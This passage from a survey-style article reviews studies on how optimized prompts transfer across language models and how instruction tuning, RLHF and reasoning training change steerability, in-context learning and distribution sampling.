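This study uses a third measure, how closely the output matches the output from the full prompt. By that measure, shortening a prompt for one model makes it less reliable on others. But the study doesn't show how those other models would have done without any example, so the shortened prompts might still have been better than a plain instruction.

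Longer remnants generally worked better on other models. Llama-3.3-70B needed only about 29 tokens of the original example, and other models given those tokens matched the full output about half the time. Gemma-2-9B's 90-token remnant at temperature 0 gave an average match of 97% on other models. Qwen-2.5-32B's remnant of about 63 tokens at temperature 0 worked on no other model, but its 97-token remnant at temperature 0.5 worked on all of them, with an average match of 93%.

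Some models did better with another model's shortened prompt than with their own. Qwen-2.5-72B matched the full output 91% of the time with its own shortened prompt and 100% of the time with those from three other models. A deletion that doesn't affect one model's output can evidently change another's, or the same model's on a later run. All of this comes from one example prompt and two inquiries, so other prompts may give different results.

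### Model size

The evidence on size is mixed, partly because larger models are often less sensitive to changes in the prompt. In the Navigate table, accuracy varied across prompts by 18.8 points for DeepSeek-1.5B but by only 3.2 for Qwen2.5-32B. A model that solves nearly every question with any reasonable prompt can't have a large transfer gap, which also helps explain why GPT-5 lost so much less than Llama on HumanEval.

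Moving a prompt from a large model to a much smaller one seems riskier. DeepSeek-1.5B scored 58.4% with Qwen2.5-32B's prompt, almost 19 points lower than with its own prompt. Zhao and colleagues suggest that small models follow long or complex instructions poorly. But Llama-3.1-8B improved with prompts from larger models, so a moderate difference in size does not necessarily lower scores.

The size of the source model is a poor guide to how well its prompts work on other models. Jev's prompt helped stronger chess players, and shortened prompts from the 9-billion-parameter Gemma transferred better than those from 70-billion-parameter models. These results come from quite different tasks, and neither study varied model size while keeping everything else fixed.

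Zhang, Ergen and colleagues (2026), in *SPRIG*, optimized general system prompts for many tasks at once. Their search combined sentences from a pool of 9,000 and tested the combinations on 42 benchmarks. The resulting prompts raised average scores on three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters by about 10%. The researchers write in the abstract that the prompts generalize effectively across model families and sizes, but in the introduction they write that optimization had minimal effects on larger models. A prompt may count as generalizing if it does no harm on a large model, but that is little reason to use it there.

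### Model family

Prompts from the same model family don't always work well either. Llama-3.1-8B did better with Qwen's prompts than with its own, and Qwen-2.5-32B's shortest prompt failed on Qwen-2.5-72B as well as on models from other developers. Wang and colleagues found that performance dropped when prompts were moved between models within both the Llama and Qwen families.

The question-by-question results of Chlenski and colleagues are similarly mixed. With the ten shared prompts, the *r*² between two models' shifts in preference averaged about 0.2 within the Llama family and 0.08 between families. It was 0.10 between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. With another set of prompts, each optimized for a single model, the *r*² for the two GPT models fell to zero, even though their answers agreed closely.

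Model family might still matter for prompts that depend on a particular chat template or way of calling tools. Most of these tests would not show this effect, because the researchers used ordinary instructions and put them into each model's own format.

### What the prompt contains

The content of a prompt probably predicts how well it transfers between models better than its source does. In the chess study, the optimizer with the best average result on Flash Lite produced prompts that were 78% worked examples, while the best optimizer for Jev mainly wrote chess advice and formatting rules. The two prompts that Lesort and colleagues moved probably had a similar make-up. Advice to look at checks and captures first is useful to any player, but examples may suit only the model that helped select them.

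Worked examples can lower a model's accuracy even when the prompt isn't moved to another model. One optimizer took puzzles that GPT-5.6 Luna had solved correctly and added them to Luna's prompt, which lowered its accuracy from 31.7% to 23.2%. The same method raised Flash Lite's accuracy by six points. Models evidently differ in how they respond to worked examples, which would make prompts that contain such examples harder to move between models.

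Very specific instructions may also transfer poorly. *No Loss, No Gain* describes how optimizers that learn from failures tend to fill a prompt with details about individual cases. Its method, GRACE, periodically has a model merge repeated points and replace narrow rules with broader ones. The paper reports that prompts GRACE found on DeepSeek-V3 transfer to other models better than those from other optimizers. Alfageeh and colleagues compressed prompts differently, by deleting anything that one model could do without, including parts that other models needed.

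Changing the task can hurt a prompt's performance more than changing the model. Wang and colleagues ran GEPA on their practice coding tasks and used the resulting prompt on HumanEval. Llama-3.1-70B's score fell from 68.7% to 36.0%, even though the search had apparently used Llama itself. They suggest that the prompt had picked up features of the practice problems. Similarly, the irrelevant prompts that Batorski and colleagues tested lost more performance on new tasks than on new models.

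None of these studies isolates the effect of a prompt's content, because the prompts also came from different models and optimizers. To test this effect directly, researchers could write three prompts for the same source model, one made of task rules, one of examples and one of fixes for the model's typical mistakes, and then try all three on other model families.

### Personas and other habits in human-written prompts

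People often include a persona in their prompts, a line that tells the model to act as an expert or a helpful assistant. Zhang and colleagues note that developers such as OpenAI and Microsoft have often included such lines in recommended or default prompts. "Role" was one of nine categories of sentence in the pool for their search, but the search selected role sentences far less often than chance would predict. It favoured sentences that told the model to reason in steps, break a problem down or rephrase the question first.

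This suggests that a persona is one of the less valuable parts of a general prompt, though personas may still have an effect. The search rewarded average performance over 42 benchmarks, so a persona line that helped with writing but hurt at mathematics would have tended to drop out. The result also doesn't show whether the same persona can help one model and harm another. The chess results don't show this either, because GEPA's prompts mixed persona lines with chess advice and formatting rules.

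Human-written prompts also avoid one cause of poor transfer, because no automatic search has fitted them to a model. But people may have adjusted them by hand over months, adding a warning or an example each time the old model made a mistake. Those additions are the parts a new model is least likely to need. The simplest check is to run the old prompt and a short plain one on the same set of real tasks. This measures the old prompt's gain over the plain one without a new search, but not how much a search could add.

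## How fine-tuning changes which prompts work

Fine-tuning can change which prompts work on a model, much as switching to another model can. Plain instructions start to work after very little training. Some prompts that ask for behaviour the training did not favour work less well, and this effect tends to grow as training continues.

### Training on answers without requests

Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 1,030 good answers with the requests left blank, so the model never saw which request each answer belonged to. They also fine-tuned another copy of the base model on the full pairs of requests and answers, and an automatic judge compared the two models' answers to new requests. The table includes the same test on OLMo-7B, whose developers had not intentionally put instruction data in its pretraining.

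| Training data | Llama-2-7B, wins against the normally tuned copy | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Answers only | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| School mathematics problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

A win rate of 50% would mean equal quality, so training on answers alone achieved most of the effect. Hewitt and colleagues think the base model already connects requests with suitable answers. In their tests, base Llama gave a request's own answer a higher probability than another request's answer 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% for the tuned version. After a request for a tiramisu recipe, a base model may therefore rate a recipe as more probable than an explanation of kickball, but rate a second request as more probable than either. Training on answers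 makes all answers more probable, and the model then gives the right one because it already ranked that answer above the others.

Even narrow training data had this effect. A model trained only to write poems from titles used ordinary prose to answer a question about the names of US states. Models trained on chess data were the exception and answered almost everything with chess moves.

Hewitt and colleagues then adjusted base Llama's token probabilities with three handwritten rules, without changing its weights. The rules made stopping more likely as an answer grew longer, penalized repetition, and changed the probabilities of 15 specific tokens. This gave a win rate of 24.4%, and removing any one rule cut it to between 10% and 17%.

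The success of such simple rules suggests that the base model's 2.4% understates its ability to interpret requests. The model seems to have received them inside unfamiliar chat markers, and the software always chose the most probable token, which encourages repetition. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, base models gave fairly good answers without examples when the software penalized repetition.

Models still benefit from training on requests paired with answers. An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, also trained models on answers alone and counted how many of a prompt's requirements they met. Llama-3.1-8B met 69% of the requirements after training on answers alone and 77% after training on pairs. When one prompt asked for exam questions, each followed by keywords in brackets, the model trained on answers alone put the keywords first.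 So a model may need little training to answer a request, but more to follow its details.

### Measuring how much tuning has to add

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measured how much information it takes to adapt a model to a task:

complexity = length of the shortest program that reaches a given score using the model

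The program can contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights, all compressed. Nobody can be sure of finding the shortest program, so the measured lengths are upper limits.

Without help, the three base models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the GSM8K school mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the score of the largest model, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2%. On IFEval, which checks whether answers follow precise instructions, all three models reached their best scores with programs slightly longer than 1.25 megabytes, compared with the terabytes of text used in their pretraining.

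Prompts gave the best results only among the shortest programs. When longer programs were allowed, training on examples worked better, and the longest successful programs stored changes to the model's weights. Training can therefore bring out more of what a base model can do than a prompt can.

After the developers' own post-training, anything beyond about 1.25 kilobytes made little difference. This fits the idea that tuning makes existing abilities easier to reach, but the result is also partly due to the developers including training data for both tests.

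Fine-tuning can make an ability easier to access through prompts without improving it. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) reports that tuning raised OLMo 2 models' scores on open-ended questions about a story by up to 52.4 points. Tuning did not improve their scores on an implicit version of the task, and the smallest model's score fell from 88.5% to 78.0%.

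### Adapting to unfamiliar preferences

Demonstrations can bring out something the model learned in training, such as how to translate a word, or supply information it could not have learned there, such as one person's tastes. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) introduced the term in-context steerability to distinguish the use of such new information from the use of existing knowledge.

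They collected more than 90 tasks that require this ability. In one, the model gets a person's answers to some survey questions and predicts the next answer. In another, it gets numbers drawn from an unknown distribution and predicts further draws. They compared the base and tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each tuned model also received the demonstrations in two chat formats, and only its best format counted, so an unsuitable layout probably doesn't explain poor results.

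On tasks that required learning something new from demonstrations, tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in only 7. Two of those 7 involved predicting which chatbot answers a person would prefer, which is close to what models learn in preference training. The tuned models could still use demonstrations on ordinary tests of knowledge and ability, where tuning raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2.

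Fine-tuning often reduced accuracy only slightly. On a survey of personal values, Gemma's accuracy fell from 42.1% to 40.4%. But its average loss, the negative log probability of the person's actual answer, rose from 1.50 to 4.10, which means the typical probability it gave that answer fell from about 22% to 2%. The tuned model was wrong about as often but much more confident, which matters to anyone who wants to know how likely each answer is.

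Sorensen and colleagues suggest that tuning gives models priors too strong for demonstrations to override, or that tuning relies too heavily on tasks with one correct answer. They did not test either explanation, and the released models differ from their base versions in many ways.

### Training a model toward one side

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) changed one thing at a time. They used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers from opposite ends of one of six value dimensions, such as individual choice versus group loyalty or flexibility versus predictability. For example, one question is whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open.

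The experiment had four steps:

1. Train a separate copy of a model toward each side of each dimension, which makes 12 copies. Keep all questions about work and family, and a third of the others, for testing.
2. Ask the test questions without guidance, to find the model's default answers.
3. Ask them again with an instruction to follow one side, and then with an instruction to follow the other. Count a question as steerable only if the model obeys both times.
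4. Describe each side in turn and ask which answer matches it. Count a question as recognized only if the model is right both times.

Dierking and colleagues used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4. They also used RLHF on Llama-3.1 and DPO on GPT-4.1 mini. The table shows Llama-3.1's average results with SFT. The last column gives results after further training on questions like those in step 4.

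| Share of test questions | Before training | After one-sided SFT | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained side chosen by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Both instructions followed | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Both sides recognized | 76% | 11% | 94% |

The figure is 50% because it averages over copies trained toward opposite sides. The change also extended to work and family, which the training questions did not cover, so the models had not just memorized answers.

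RLHF and DPO also made models harder to steer. With DPO, the share of steerable questions stayed above 80% when a strong penalty kept the model close to its starting point, but fell below 25% with the weakest penalty.

The loss was much smaller when models answered in their own words. A judge rated how well each answer followed its instruction from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning that the answer favoured neither side. Llama's average rating for instructions to take the side opposite to its training fell from 6.28 to 5.12. At one checkpoint, Llama almost never chose that side when given two options, but its written answers still leaned toward that side. A multiple-choice test can therefore make a model look almost impossible to steer when ordinary requests still partly work.

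### How a weak penalty enlarges a small preference

RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, called regularization. Dierking and colleagues write the objective as:

average reward − (1/β) × KL(new model, starting model)

KL is the divergence between the two models' answers, and a larger β means a weaker penalty. For each prompt, the best possible solution is:

P_new(answer) ∝ P_start(answer) × exp(β × reward)

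If one answer earns Δ more reward than the other, its odds become:

new odds = starting odds × exp(β × Δ)

Suppose the starting model chooses each answer half the time. The table shows how often the ideal solution would choose the answer with the higher reward.

| β | Reward gap of 0.01 | Reward gap of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 51% | 62% |
| 20 | 55% | 88% |
| 100 | 73% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

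A small preference can therefore become a near certainty even when the reward stays the same. In the experiment, typical gaps were 0.08 to 0.50 when the preference data always favoured one side, and at most 0.01 when it favoured that side 55% of the time.

The trained models moved in the predicted direction, but less far than predicted. With the 55% data, they chose the favoured side on 47% of questions at β = 5 and 70% at β = 1,000. Training may have ended before the models reached the ideal solution. The reward models also often failed to favour the intended side when the data was so evenly split.

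The formula explains the change in default answers but not the loss of steerability, because it treats each prompt separately and the training questions did not tell the model which side to take. In written answers, the RLHF models became harder to steer during training at every value of β, and those with the weakest penalty ended up among the easiest to steer.

### Failure to recognize or refusal to comply

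A model might fail to take the opposite side because it cannot identify that side's answer, or because it can but gives its usual answer anyway. Dierking and colleagues included the recognition questions to separate these cases. On most questions where steering failed, recognition failed too. On a smaller group, the model identified the opposite side's answer but did not give it when steered.

Training on recognition questions then restored steerability to 95%, although none of the questions required the model to take a side. The models mostly kept their trained defaults, so a model can have a strong default and still follow other instructions.

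Dierking and colleagues do not conclude that lost recognition causes lost steerability. The two kinds of prompt use similar wording, so training on one could directly improve answers to the other. A model that has learned to always pick the trained side's answer would also fail both tests. It would get recognition right for one side and wrong for the other, which the scoring counts as a failure to recognize. The written answers suggest that the models kept much of their knowledge of the opposite side.

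A smaller test with US opinion surveys also weakens the evidence for a link between steerability and recognition. On political questions, one-sided training lowered steerability from 46% to 31%, while recognition rose from 13% to 33%. Training on recognition then raised both to about 65%.

The recovery had some drawbacks. One of the 12 copies kept its trained default on only 35% of questions, and another gave a usable written answer only 21% of the time.

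These experiments do not show how much steerability deployed models have lost. Each copy learned from a few hundred questions whose answers all pointed the same way, while developers train assistants on many tasks and values together. Dierking and colleagues say they did not intend the setup to represent deployed models. The released models that Sorensen and colleagues tested are closer to ordinary use, and they also lost steerability, but far less than a fall from 88% to 0.9%.

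### Describing a distribution without sampling from it

Some prompts are meant to produce varied answers rather than a particular view. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, then ran the prompt 200 times. The model answered A every time. When they asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78% of runs.

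They measured the error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between the actual and intended probabilities. Always answering A gives:

½ × (|1 − 0.7| + |0 − 0.3|) = 0.3

Over five such tasks, the average error was 0.52 with a plain request, 0.50 with demonstrations and 0.43 with step-by-step reasoning. When GPT-4o described the whole distribution in one answer, the error was 0.03. Raising the temperature could not fix the problem, because on some tasks the model gave its most likely answer more than a million times the probability of the second most likely.

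The model got 0.03 when it only had to repeat a distribution stated in the prompt. A test on 100 US opinion questions is better evidence of knowledge, because the model had to estimate the results. Its direct estimates had an error of 0.22, compared with 0.46 when it answered as 100 different people and the researchers counted the answers. Changing the wording and the order of the options between runs reduced the 0.46 error by 21%.

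Tuning seems to increase the error. The average error was about 0.20 for the base versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, but 0.34, 0.45 and 0.54 for the tuned versions. In OLMo 2, it rose from 0.24 for the base model to 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after RLVR. Qwen2.5-Coder, which had much more training on code but no instruction tuning, did slightly better than its base model, at 0.17. So the increase in the Qwen family came from instruction tuning rather than code training.

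The base models were imperfect too, and all of them failed on the two hardest distributions. The practical way to get random answers is to have the model describe the distribution and then sample from it with ordinary software.

### Demonstrations and step-by-step prompts for reasoning models

Reasoning models are trained with reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers, and they write out their reasoning before they answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes one such model. Its developers first fine-tuned it on thousands of examples of readable reasoning, then used reinforcement learning, a second round of SFT that included other kinds of tasks, and more reinforcement learning.

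"Let's think step by step" helped InstructGPT a lot, as it often answered arithmetic problems before working through them. A reasoning model already works through a problem without being asked, so the phrase probably helps it much less. *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, an analysis of more than 100 papers with new tests on 14 models, found that step-by-step prompts helped mainly with mathematics and logic. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, they made almost no difference unless the question or answer contained an equals sign. Step-by-step prompts were therefore most useful on the kinds of task that reasoning training covers best, but the analysis did not examine reasoning models separately.

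Advice about demonstrations has also changed. *Challenges in Ensuring AI Safety in DeepSeek-R1 Models* (2025) recommends leaving demonstrations out of prompts for DeepSeek-R1 because they lower its performance on complex tasks. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), R1's developers list the model's sensitivity to prompts among the problems still to solve.

But demonstrations can help R1 a great deal on other tasks. *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that its accuracy at sorting Amazon reviews into five levels rose from 76.77% without examples to 91.29% with 30. Examples can show where the boundary between four and five stars lies in a dataset, which the model can't determine exactly by reasoning. A mathematics problem usually contains everything needed to solve it, so examples add less and may distract the model.

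Demonstrations can also make tuned models worse at mathematics when those models have had no reasoning training. In *Learn the Effects, Not the Examples* (2026), a large set of demonstrations lowered the accuracy of the small model Gemma-2-2b-it on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, from 55.2% to 48.5%, but raised its score for summarizing news from 18.7 to 23.4. Researchers would have to test the same demonstrations on one model before and after reasoning training to measure what that training changes.

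For now, it makes sense to start with a clear request and add examples when the task depends on a convention that the request doesn't fully explain. Reasoning models can still benefit from written instructions, as o3-mini did in the *Strategy-Induct* tests.

### Training methods meant to preserve steerability

Someone who wants predictions about a particular person can sometimes use a base model instead of a tuned one, as Sorensen and colleagues suggest. But companies often keep their base models private, and base models are harder to direct with a plain description.

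Sorensen and colleagues' method, Spectrum Tuning, fine-tunes a base model on tasks with many acceptable answers. Each training text contains a task description followed by several examples in random order, and the model is trained only to predict the outputs. It has to spread its probability over everything that fits the description when predicting the first output, and learn from the earlier examples when predicting later ones.

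On new tasks, Spectrum-tuned models usually matched their base versions at adapting to demonstrations and sometimes beat them. They also gave more varied answers when prompted with a description alone. In 100 attempts, the Spectrum-tuned Gemma gave an average of 40.5 different valid answers, compared with 6.2 for Google's tuned version. But Spectrum-tuned models generally did worse than ordinary tuned models on standard ability tests, and they often missed precise requirements such as "in five words".

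Dierking and colleagues propose changing the RLHF objective instead. The developer decides how often each view should appear by default, and training penalizes departures from that mix:

average reward − (1/β) × KL(new model, starting model) − (1/η) × KL(views expressed, intended mix)

A smaller η makes the new penalty stronger. Suppose the intended mix is half and half, one side earns 0.1 more reward, and η is 5. As β grows without limit, the ideal solution would produce the higher-reward side 62% of the time, while ordinary RLHF would approach 100%.

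One model classifies each answer by the view it expresses, and training compares the overall mix of views with the target. In two early experiments, this moved the trained model's default views on one value dimension closer to the target while training favoured one side of a second dimension. Dierking and colleagues have not yet tested whether models trained this way can still follow instructions to take a particular side.

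In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) build control into pretraining to address a weakness of ordinary language models, which have to infer from the text what kind of text should follow. People steer base models by using framing documents to change that inference, but a hostile or misleading passage can change it too.

Castillo and colleagues' model, Mancelle-3B, receives a set of features describing the coming text through a separate channel. To make the training data, they split web documents into segments and used another model's internal activity to label each segment with features from a list of 844. Mancelle learned to predict each segment from the earlier text and the labels. The text cannot alter the channel's contents. A user can describe the desired behaviour in one sentence, and software translates this into features, though so far only roughly.

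Castillo and colleagues report that this channel steers Mancelle more strongly than prompts steer Pythia-2.8B, a comparable tuned model. Mancelle's steering was competitive with that of the more capable Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and much harder to undo with adversarial prompts, although Mancelle was trained on less than 5% as many tokens.

The control here comes from outside the text, so this is not steering by prompt in the usual sense. A channel that resists hostile prompts may also resist legitimate ones, so people who can only type text could have less influence over such a model unless its developer gives them access to the channel.
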